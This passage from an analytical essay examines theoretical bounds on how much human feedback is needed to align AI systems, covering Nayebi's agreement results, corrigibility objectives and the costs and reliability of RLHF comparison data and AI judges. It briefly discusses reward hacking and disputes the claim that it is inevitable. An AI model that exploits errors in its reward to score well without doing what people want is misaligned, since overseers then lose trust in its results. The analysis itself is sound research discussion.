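| Unlimited agents who first construct a common prior | At least $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\epsilon))$ bits | A limit on how much each bit can change anyone's beliefs, and private information with a particular structure |
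| Unlimited agents, best known method | At most $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\epsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages | Perfectly rational agents |
| Limited agents who learn by sampling | At least $e^D$ samples per objective | Priors that differ only by about $e^{-D}$ |

The second bound barely improves on the first. Since $\nu$ is at most 1 in that theorem, it adds at most 1 to a logarithm that is already 6.6 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and the order of growth stays the same.

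### Do the costs of separate pairs add up?

The factor of $N^2$ in the general bound reflects the number of pairs of agents. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), extended Aaronson's sum to many agents and added up the communication required for every pair. Adding these amounts is valid only if the bits that help one pair agree don't help the others, but one message can inform every agent.

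Suppose each of $N$ agents holds a number between 0 and 1, and the objective is a function of these numbers, such as their average. Changing one number by some amount changes the objective by at most that amount. One agent acts as a hub. The others send it their numbers, each rounded with an error of at most $\epsilon/(4N)$. The hub computes the objective and sends it to everyone, rounded with an error of at most $\epsilon/4$. All the agents then know the objective to within $\epsilon/2$, so their expectations differ by at most $\epsilon$, whatever priors they started with.

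This takes on the order of $N\log(N/\epsilon)$ bits. With 1,000 agents and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each agent other than the hub sends 18 bits and receives 8, for a total of about 26,000. Using $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits for each of the 499,500 pairs would take 3.3 million. The 26,000 bits include a separate message to every agent, so the reduction does not depend on leaving broadcasts out of the count.

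The hub shows that, for sums and similar functions, the total communication required is not the sum of what each pair requires. This doesn't refute the proposition, which claims only that some hard objectives exist. Nayebi released a newer version of the paper in November 2025, and its proof may use a harder function than the sum.

Some objectives are certainly hard, even for two agents. Suppose the objective is 1 if Alice's and Bob's lists of acceptable dishes overlap and 0 otherwise. Alice starts out almost certain that the lists overlap, and Bob starts out almost certain that they don't. Any transcript compatible with both answers fits some list of Alice's that could still overlap with Bob's, and some list of Bob's that could still have nothing in common with hers. If those are the true lists, Alice's estimate stays near 1 and Bob's near 0. To agree in every case, they must therefore solve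 set disjointness, which takes at least $n$ bits for a menu of $n$ dishes.

The proposition doesn't limit $n$, so if no failures are allowed, any number of bits can be necessary for some objective, including $N^2\log(1/\epsilon)$. But the number of bits then depends on how much private information the agents have, not on how many agents there are, so a developer who adds a thousandth annotator has no reason to expect 999 new negotiations.

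Nayebi himself attaches little importance to the quadratic dependence on $N$. In a LessWrong post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (Nayebi, 2025), he points out that AI systems often don't need to agree with each other as long as they agree with people, which reduces $N^2$ to $N$. He considers the number of objectives the more fundamental bottleneck.

### Objectives with nothing in common

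The factor of $M$ has firmer support. Suppose a diner has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of 1,024 dishes, and the utilities are unrelated. An AI system that must estimate every utility to within 0.01 needs at least 50 possible estimates per dish, or 5.6 bits. The total is about 5,800 bits for 1,024 dishes and 5.6 million bits for a million dishes.

The total grows this way because knowing one utility doesn't help predict the next. If each dish instead has ten feature scores between 0 and 1, and its utility is the average of those scores after each is multiplied by the diner's weight for that feature, also between 0 and 1, she can send just the ten weights. Six bits per weight are enough to determine her utility for every dish to within 0.01, so she sends 60 bits whether the menu has 1,024 dishes or a million.

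Nayebi's bound is for the worst case, in which the $M$ objectives share no structure. His extreme example is a separate objective for each state of the world. The number of states can be exponential in the length of a description, and the number of bits is then exponential too. The same problem arises with Nisan and Segal's bidders, who could value each bundle of goods independently of the others.

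The bound is small when there are few objectives. For five objectives, two agents and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is about 130 bits, ignoring constants. This particular bound is therefore no obstacle for a company that trains a model to be helpful, harmless, honest, private and willing to refuse some requests. But if "honest" means something different in every situation, the number of objectives $M$ is larger than five, so whether the bound matters depends mostly on how one counts the objectives.

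### Where the number of states comes in

The general lower bound doesn't contain $D$. Nayebi gets a bound that does by considering agents who first construct a common prior, using a set of equations due to Hellman and Samet, and then work towards agreement. He assumes that each bit they send changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor $\beta$. He also assumes that the agents' private information links all the states in a single network, which removing any link would disconnect.

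Nayebi defends the limit on each bit by arguing that rational agents usually revise their beliefs gradually. The limit holds for a diner who gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, because the answer "curry" is then at most three times as likely in one state as in another. But it does not hold for a diner who is always right. Her answer "curry" is impossible in every state where she prefers soup, so a single bit can eliminate half the possibilities. The sorting bounds and most of the voting bounds assume that people always answer correctly.

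Agents who don't have to obey these restrictions can sometimes agree with far less communication. Suppose there are a million possible states, and Alice and Bob's combined information always identifies the true one. Alice sends Bob everything she knows, which takes at most 20 bits. Bob works out the state and sends back its number in another 20. They then agree exactly after at most 40 bits, even if their priors were far apart. In the restricted class, the bound would be on the order of a million bits.

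The upper bound also contains $D$, for a different reason. In Nayebi's method, the agents take turns announcing their expectations along a network that connects them all. As long as they disagree, at least one message in every round of about $N$ lets some agent rule out more states. Each agent can refine its information at most $D-1$ times, so there are fewer than $ND$ refinements and on the order of $N^2D$ messages per objective. By then the agents have a common prior, and they finish with Aaronson's method. The second term is large because they have to divide the permitted failure rate among all the pairs and objectives. The bound is the same if they announce only whether an expectation is high, medium or low.

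Nayebi describes his upper and lower bounds as closely matched, which is true of how they grow with $D$ in the restricted class. In general, the gap is very large. Ignoring constants, with ten agents, five objectives and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the upper bound is more than $10^{13}$ messages however few states there are, while the general lower bound is about 1,700 bits.

Conversations of this kind also can't resolve a disagreement in which Alice and Bob have different priors and no private information, because their messages can't rule out any states and no single prior fits both sets of beliefs. The upper bound must therefore depend on the agents having enough private information to exclude this case. Yet some disagreements about values may be like this, with both sides knowing all the facts and weighing them differently.

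### Agents that have to sample

Real agents can't do perfect Bayesian reasoning. Nayebi models limited agents as able to evaluate an objective in a given state and to draw random states from another agent's prior. To interpret a message, such an agent has to estimate what the sender would have said in other states, which requires simulating how the sender interpreted the previous message, and so on back to the first message. Each message adds a layer to this tree of samples and multiplies its size by at least $40/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, ten messages require about $10^{26}$ samples.

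Nayebi's method takes time exponential in the number of states, because the number of messages can be on the order of $N^2D$. In his example with two agents, a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances of 1/2, the bound on the number of samples and evaluations is about $10^{10^{13}}$.

That figure is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't prove that limited agents need nearly that much. Bob could adopt Alice's estimate, and they would agree after one message. The figure in the example is large because the method requires each agent to behave so much like an ideal Bayesian that an outside observer can hardly tell the difference. An AI system that defers to a person's stated estimate doesn't have to meet this requirement, but it would discard whatever it knows that the person doesn't.

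Nayebi's lower bound uses a needle-in-a-haystack construction, in which two agents' priors differ only by a small amount $\nu$, concentrated on a rare state. A method that learns by sampling random states needs on the order of $1/\nu$ samples to find a state with probability $\nu$ and so detect the difference. Setting $\nu$ to about $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, makes the number of samples exponential in $D$. With 100 states, it is about $10^{43}$.

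The exponential comes from the choice of $\nu$. A state that turns up once in a million draws takes about a million draws to find, however many states there are. When priors differ by only $e^{-D}$, agents with the same information have expectations that differ by no more than that, which is far less than any ordinary $\epsilon$, so they already agree before drawing any samples. The proposition bounds the work a sampling method needs to find and reconcile the difference in priors.

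An average over all states hides a catastrophe that happens once in a billion cases. Nayebi notes that the framework can model such cases by making the rare event itself the objective. A developer who relies on random prompts may never see the event. But the bound doesn't apply to a developer who deliberately writes prompts that lead to the dangerous state, because they don't have to wait for it to come up by chance.

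### What Nayebi recommends

Nayebi draws two practical conclusions. The first is to keep the number of objectives small, either by choosing a few that suit the setting or by finding some that nearly everyone accepts. A coding assistant, for example, has to write working, well-documented code but doesn't need a complete theory of morality. For objectives that nearly everyone accepts, he proposes corrigibility, roughly an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown. His version has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task.

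He also concludes that developers should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of the state space, because they can't cover all of it evenly. He argues that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its reward function without doing what people want, is inevitable in large state spaces.

The sampling bound shows that some rare states will go unexamined, but this alone does not make reward hacking "inevitable". The learned reward also has to be wrong in one of those states, and the trained system has to find the error and gain by exploiting it. Whether the reward is wrong there depends on how well it generalizes. If a diner's utilities are weighted sums of dishes' features, the waiter can use the diner's answers to predict preferences for dishes that neither has seen. The waiter can't do this if the preferences are arbitrary, and Nayebi's worst case allows arbitrary objectives. The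 recommendation to look for trouble where it would do the most harm makes sense whether or not the reward generalizes.

### Does pretraining pay most of the bill?

Before a language model receives any feedback, its developers train it to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people want, regret and disapprove of. In the comments on Nayebi's post, one reader argued that this pretraining makes a large number of bits less of a problem. Human values could be complex and fragile yet still almost entirely deducible from the text, so the developers would afterwards only have to point the model to the right part of what it had learned.

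Nayebi replied that pretraining doesn't get around the bound, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of hypotheses, and building that index requires resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining. The bits must still be obtained at some stage. The reader agreed but noted that 30 trillion tokens contain about $10^{15}$ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

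Nayebi's bound is on the total information exchanged, whether it comes from a sentence someone posted online years ago or an answer a developer has to buy today. Someone planning a feedback budget cares mainly about the answers they have to buy. If pretraining on existing text narrows the possibilities to a million sets of values, identifying one of them takes only 20 more bits.

The worst case also doesn't indicate how many bits people still have to supply. It assumes the least convenient priors and objectives, whereas pretraining is meant to give the model convenient ones. On the other hand, most of the $10^{15}$ bits of text concern spelling, facts and style rather than values. The text also records the values of people who disagree with each other, and predicting what each of them would write doesn't settle whose wishes the model should follow. The reader's argument works if the remaining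 choice is small and people can express it reliably in a few answers. Neither condition has been proved, and a theorem about the worst case can't rule either of them out.

### The channel between wanting and answering

Information theory can also treat feedback as a channel. A person's preferences pass through her judgement and then through the answer format, and the developer sees only the output. No later step can restore information that an earlier step has lost. If a reviewer can't tell secure code from insecure code, her answers carry no information about how much she values security, whatever rating scale the developer gives her.

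Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on error when a person's answers carry limited information about her values. Suppose a developer wants to identify which of a million equally likely sets of values a person holds, which takes about 20 bits. Suppose also that her answers can convey only 10 of those bits in total, because she repeats the same mistakes each time she is asked. Any method then fails at least about 45% of the time, even with unlimited answers. If her errors were independent, each new answer would add information and this lower bound would disappear.

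A type of result known as a PAC-Bayes bound works in the opposite direction. It limits how much worse a model can do on new answers than on the ones it was trained on. The limit depends on the number of answers $n$ and on how far training has moved the model from its starting point, measured as an amount of information $K$. With 95% confidence, the extra error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(2\sqrt n/0.05)}{2n}},$$

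where $K$ is in natural units of about 1.44 bits. With 100,000 independent answers and $K = 1{,}000$, this is 7 percentage points. The bound stops improving if $K$ keeps growing in proportion to $n$. At a 25% error rate an answer carries at most 0.19 bits, and a model that moved by that much with every answer would have a bound of about 26 percentage points no matter how many answers it received.

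The two bounds concern different kinds of error unless the developer assumes that people's answers reflect what they want. A model can predict a reviewer's answers almost perfectly, including those shaped by flattery or oversights, and still be wrong about what she would want if she understood the code.

To get a lower bound for a real system from the channel model, a developer would need to know how much a person's judgements reveal about her values. Repeating questions can show how consistent she is, but she may be consistently mistaken. The developer would also have to decide how many sets of values to distinguish, and the bound depends directly on that choice. The PAC-Bayes bound is easier to calculate, since the developer knows $n$ and can estimate $K$ by comparing the model before and after training, but it applies only to predicting answers.

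### Average error instead of the worst case

Rate-distortion theory studies how many bits are needed to describe something random to within a given average error. Applied to preferences, it considers a person with typical preferences instead of the person whose preferences are hardest to describe.

Suppose diners' utilities for each dish follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the developer accepts a typical error of $e$. If the utilities are independent, the minimum is

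$$\log_2\frac{\sigma}{e}$$

bits per dish. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $e = 0.05$ that is 2 bits, or 2,048 bits for 1,024 dishes. If instead all the utilities are combinations of ten equally important independent tastes, the same average error takes only 20 bits. The developer pays for the variety in people's preferences, and the length of the menu has no effect of its own.

This model needs a probability distribution over what people might want and a measure of how bad each error is. Both are hard to supply for an open-ended system, and without them the formula yields numbers only for invented examples like this one. Average error can also be the wrong thing to control. A description that is slightly wrong about every dish may have the same average error as one that is perfect except that it misses a fatal allergy. To tell them apart, the measure of error would have to give the allergy an enormous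 weight, so someone would have to know about it in advance.

The minimum is also a limit for an ideal description, written by someone who knows all her utilities and can encode many of them together. A diner who only answers "A or B?" questions will usually have to answer more of them than the number of bits the formula gives.

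## What the bounds imply for feedback budgets

A developer who wants a language model to give the reply a user would like best has to work out from these bounds how many answers to collect and how much they will cost. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, or about $2^{1561}$.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates that each comparison costs about $1.30, which we can use as the price of an answer. The estimate is based on what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers, divided by the number of samples it collected.

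| Goal | Answers needed | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| The user names her favourite reply | 1,561 bits | The time to write one reply |
| Find her favourite by comparisons, with no assumptions | About 2¹⁵⁶¹ comparisons | Out of reach |
| Find a reply in the top 1% of what the model writes | 298 comparisons per prompt | $390 per prompt |
| Fit a linear reward with 4,096 features to within 0.1 | 410,000 comparisons | $530,000 |

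If the user's preferences can be anything, finding her favourite by comparisons is infeasible. It would take about $10^{470}$ comparisons, and eight billion people answering once a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{28}$.

Finding a good reply to one prompt takes far fewer comparisons than learning the linear reward. If the developer samples 299 replies from the model, there is a 95% probability that at least one is in the top 1% of the model's replies, and 298 reliable comparisons find the best of the sample. This works whatever the user's preferences are, but every new prompt needs its own comparisons. After about 1,400 prompts, the developer would have used as many comparisons as it takes to learn the linear reward, which covers all prompts.

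The figure for the linear reward, about 410,000 comparisons, is $d/\epsilon^2$ with $d = 4{,}096$ features and a typical error of $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the predicted difference between two replies. It leaves out a constant factor. An answer's Fisher information is at most 1/4, so for maximum likelihood the constant is at least about 4, and 1.6 million comparisons would be more realistic. An error of 0.1 is a demanding target, though, since it moves a 50% win rate only to 52.5%.

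The next table shows how the bill changes, again without the constant.

| Features | Error | Groups with their own reward | Comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 1 | 410,000 | $530,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 | $13,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 1 | 16,000 | $21,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 1 | 41 million | $53 million |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 410 million | $530 million |

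The table leaves out reply length. Replies of 200 tokens would square the number of outcomes but wouldn't change the number of comparisons needed for a linear reward. The number of groups matters much more if each group needs its own weights. If the weights of 1,000 groups were all mixtures of the same ten sets of weights, there would be about 51,000 unknown numbers instead of 4.1 million, and that count suggests a budget of around 5 million comparisons.

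### What developers collect

Most public preference datasets contain far fewer than 410,000 comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 human-annotated samples. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists 83,000 entries for PKU-SafeRLHF and 77,000 for Skywork-Reward-Preference. According to Sekhari and colleagues, InstructGPT used roughly 30,000 pieces of feedback, though some were rankings of several responses. If every piece had ranked nine responses, together they would be equal to about 135,000 comparisons by Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb.

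With 40,476 comparisons, 4,096 features and a constant of 4, the typical error would be about 0.64, enough for a model to predict a 65% preference between two equally preferred options. If reward models trained on such datasets do better, it is probably because preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 independent features, or because pretraining has already provided some of the information that the comparisons would otherwise have to supply.

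*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to the larger figure. It reports that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, while software curated tens of millions more. Its annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, so people probably labelled far fewer than 500,000 pairs from scratch.

The same project puts the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so 410,000 comparisons would cost $41,000 to $287,000. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example. Simpler judgements can cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people recruited online labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each. The $1.30 is therefore at the high end, but none of these prices is for a specialist checking a proof or a long program.

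### Time, mistakes and tiredness

Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. At those speeds, 410,000 comparisons take between 1,100 and 34,000 hours, and the upper figure is about 17 years of full-time work for one person. The team had fewer than 20 annotators, and at its fastest weekly pace it would have needed more than two and a half years to make that many comparisons. If each person answered only about 40 questions, as in the heart transplant study, the developer would need about 10,000 people.

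Their answers would also be noisy. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% between annotators for Anthropic's helpfulness data. Two people with the same preferences who each make independent mistakes a quarter of the time would agree 62.5% of the time, since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. So the 25% error rate in our examples is realistic if all the disagreement is noise. If some of it reflects real differences between people, they make fewer mistakes, but a single reward function can't fit everyone.

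The bounds also assume that an annotator's thousandth answer is as reliable as her first. If tiredness raised her error rate from 25% to 35%, each answer would carry about a third as much information, and the developer would need nearly three times as many. Paying her to stop earlier could then be cheaper than paying for more answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a question's simplicity and the uncertainty of its answer among the criteria for choosing it. These criteria often conflict, because the comparisons with the least predictable answers tend to be close calls, which are tiring to judge.

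Developers can also raise agreement by discarding data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes its high reliability to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement. Such filtering reduces noise, but it also removes evidence about where people want different things, which a developer would need to serve more than one group.

### Choosing better questions

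A developer can also try to learn more from each answer by choosing which pairs to ask about. Five experiments tested this between 2024 and 2026, but none collected new answers from people.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports the largest saving relative to random pairs, from a simulation with 100 items. The simulation measured how well each method's scores correlated with the items' true values. The paper's method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds, like a Swiss chess tournament, and favours pairs whose results are hard to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, a saving of about 86% of the labels.

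That is more than one would expect from theory. With this spread of values, an evenly matched pair carries only about one and a half times as much information under Bradley-Terry as a random pair, although the simulation also allows ties, which add some information. Two details of the pseudocode may explain part of the gap. The Bradley-Terry fit stops after 20 small steps, so it may be incomplete when there are few comparisons. The rule for choosing pairs, as written, also uses a formula that contains the items' true values, which a developer wouldn't know.

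When options have features, the developer can plan the questions in advance. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose how often to ask each question so that the remaining uncertainty about the feature weights has the smallest possible volume. Suppose a waiter has 2,000 possible questions, 1,999 about spice and one about sweetness. If he picks at random, he will hardly ever ask about sweetness, but the design gives that question a large share of the budget.

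The tests of this design used 2,000 questions from each of two existing datasets, with answers simulated from a model fitted to the data. On one dataset, with five responses per question and 100 features, 150 rankings did as well as 500 chosen by the best competing method. On the other, with two responses and 36 features, 300 comparisons matched 1,000 from the closest baselines, which included random choice. The design needed 70% fewer labels in both cases. It needs no feedback along the way, so annotators can do all the work in one batch. But real answers might not fit the linear model that generated the simulated ones.

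The evidence from language models is less clear. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) modified direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version requests a label only when the model's prediction of which response people prefer is uncertain, and otherwise trains on that prediction. The theory behind this method removes the factor of $A^3$ from the bound by Sekhari and colleagues. The method used 32,000 labels from an existing dataset, compared with 62,000 for standard DPO, and had a slightly higher average score on six benchmarks, 59.01 against 58.66.

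The result depends heavily on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Without it, the average is 61.70 for the new method and 62.01 for standard DPO. Standard DPO had reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so a developer could have used over 40% fewer labels by stopping early. When Ji and colleagues dropped the guessed labels and kept only the question selection, the average fell to about 58.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the guesses rather than from asking better questions.

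*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a tenfold reduction in labels. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small reward models predict which of any two a person would choose. The algorithm then selects the pair on which these predictions differ most for labeling. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that had used 200,000 labels on responses from the original model. At $1.30 per label, that would save about $234,000.

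Part of this gain comes from updating the model after every 64 answers, which the standard method doesn't do. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and the same model judged the results. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, based on extrapolating the standard method's curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection of comparison pairs during DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and labels from AI judges. Active selection hardly changed how often the trained model won, and it took about 20 times as long per update. It did help with one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when the pairs were random.

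The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from nearly opposite selection rules. Oh and colleagues tested a single rule, which picks the prompts where the model's responses vary most and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if those predictions are right, human comparisons of these pairs provide the least information. The DeepMind algorithm selects pairs on which its reward models disagree.

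### Paying an AI judge instead

Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of an AI-labelled pair at 1 to 2 cents, including writing the conversation. At that price, 410,000 comparisons cost between $4,200 and $7,900. AI judges make each query cheaper, but the query and sample bounds still apply because a given accuracy takes just as many comparisons. The developer also learns the AI judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

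Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with an AI judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. With 50 pairs per task, each figure could easily be off by 12 points. The judge they tested was the one that evaluated the trained models, and a different judge had labelled the training data.

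The second judge voted 32 times on every pair, and about 92% of its helpfulness votes matched its own majority. Because its votes are this stable, it mostly repeats the same mistakes, and more votes would remove little of its disagreement with people.

At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on AI-labelled data did at least as well as models trained on any of the human datasets. $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-labelled pairs on helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, two of three models outperformed the best AI-trained versions on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

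This comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the labels. Banerjee and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, and the responses in the two kinds of data came from different sources. A model could therefore have improved by imitating better writing, even if the labels were no better. An AI judge also decided which models were best. Human labels were not uniformly good either, since models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit scores did worse than untrained ones.

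Using AI labels for most of the data and human labels where the AI judge is weakest may work better than using only one kind. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model trained on AI labels plus targeted human labels for 6–7% of the data beat one trained entirely on human labels, according to another AI judge. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen data helped less. If this result carried over to our example, 25,000 human comparisons and 410,000 AI labels would cost about $37,000 instead of $530,000.

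Some results also suggest that AI labels need human support. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated pairs, whereas pairs curated with the help of human labels steadily improved the reward model. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found that GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses. AI judges are probably least reliable where human judgements are hardest to get, and their consistent errors won't show up as noise.

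### Answers longer than one bit

People can also give more information per answer. *HelpSteer* (2023) had annotators rate each response on several attributes, and argues that this scales better than comparing responses because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. The number does grow that fast if annotators compare every pair, but sorting would need far fewer comparisons if the answers were reliable.

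A written principle can settle many comparisons at once. A diner who tells the waiter that she never eats fried food settles every choice between a fried dish and an acceptable unfried one. In the budget for a linear reward, a principle that correctly ruled out half of the 4,096 features would halve the number of comparisons and save about $266,000.

This relaxes the bounds on queries, which assume that every answer is "A" or "B", but not the bounds on bits. By the rate-distortion formula, describing 4,096 independent weights with an error a tenth of their spread takes at least about 13,600 bits. The 410,000 comparisons therefore supply only about a thirtieth of a bit each. A 20-token instruction could carry up to 312 bits. Ordinary English carries far less, but such an instruction could still replace many comparisons.

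Whoever interprets the instruction can misread it, though. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI judge compares responses according to written principles. If the judge misreads a principle, it will make the same mistake on every pair the principle covers. Explanations written by a model have a similar problem. Asghari and colleagues suggest that a person could check an AI system's reasons for preferring one response, which may be easier than comparing two long responses unaided. They leave this to future work.

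The heart transplant study was a small test of whether people's own written explanations help predict their choices. The best language model had participants' written reasons as well as their answers, but it predicted their later choices no better than weighted sums fitted to the answers alone. But the problem had only six features, and about 40 comparisons per person had already revealed most of what there was to learn. With thousands of features, comparisons would leave much more unknown, and a few sentences from each person might help more.
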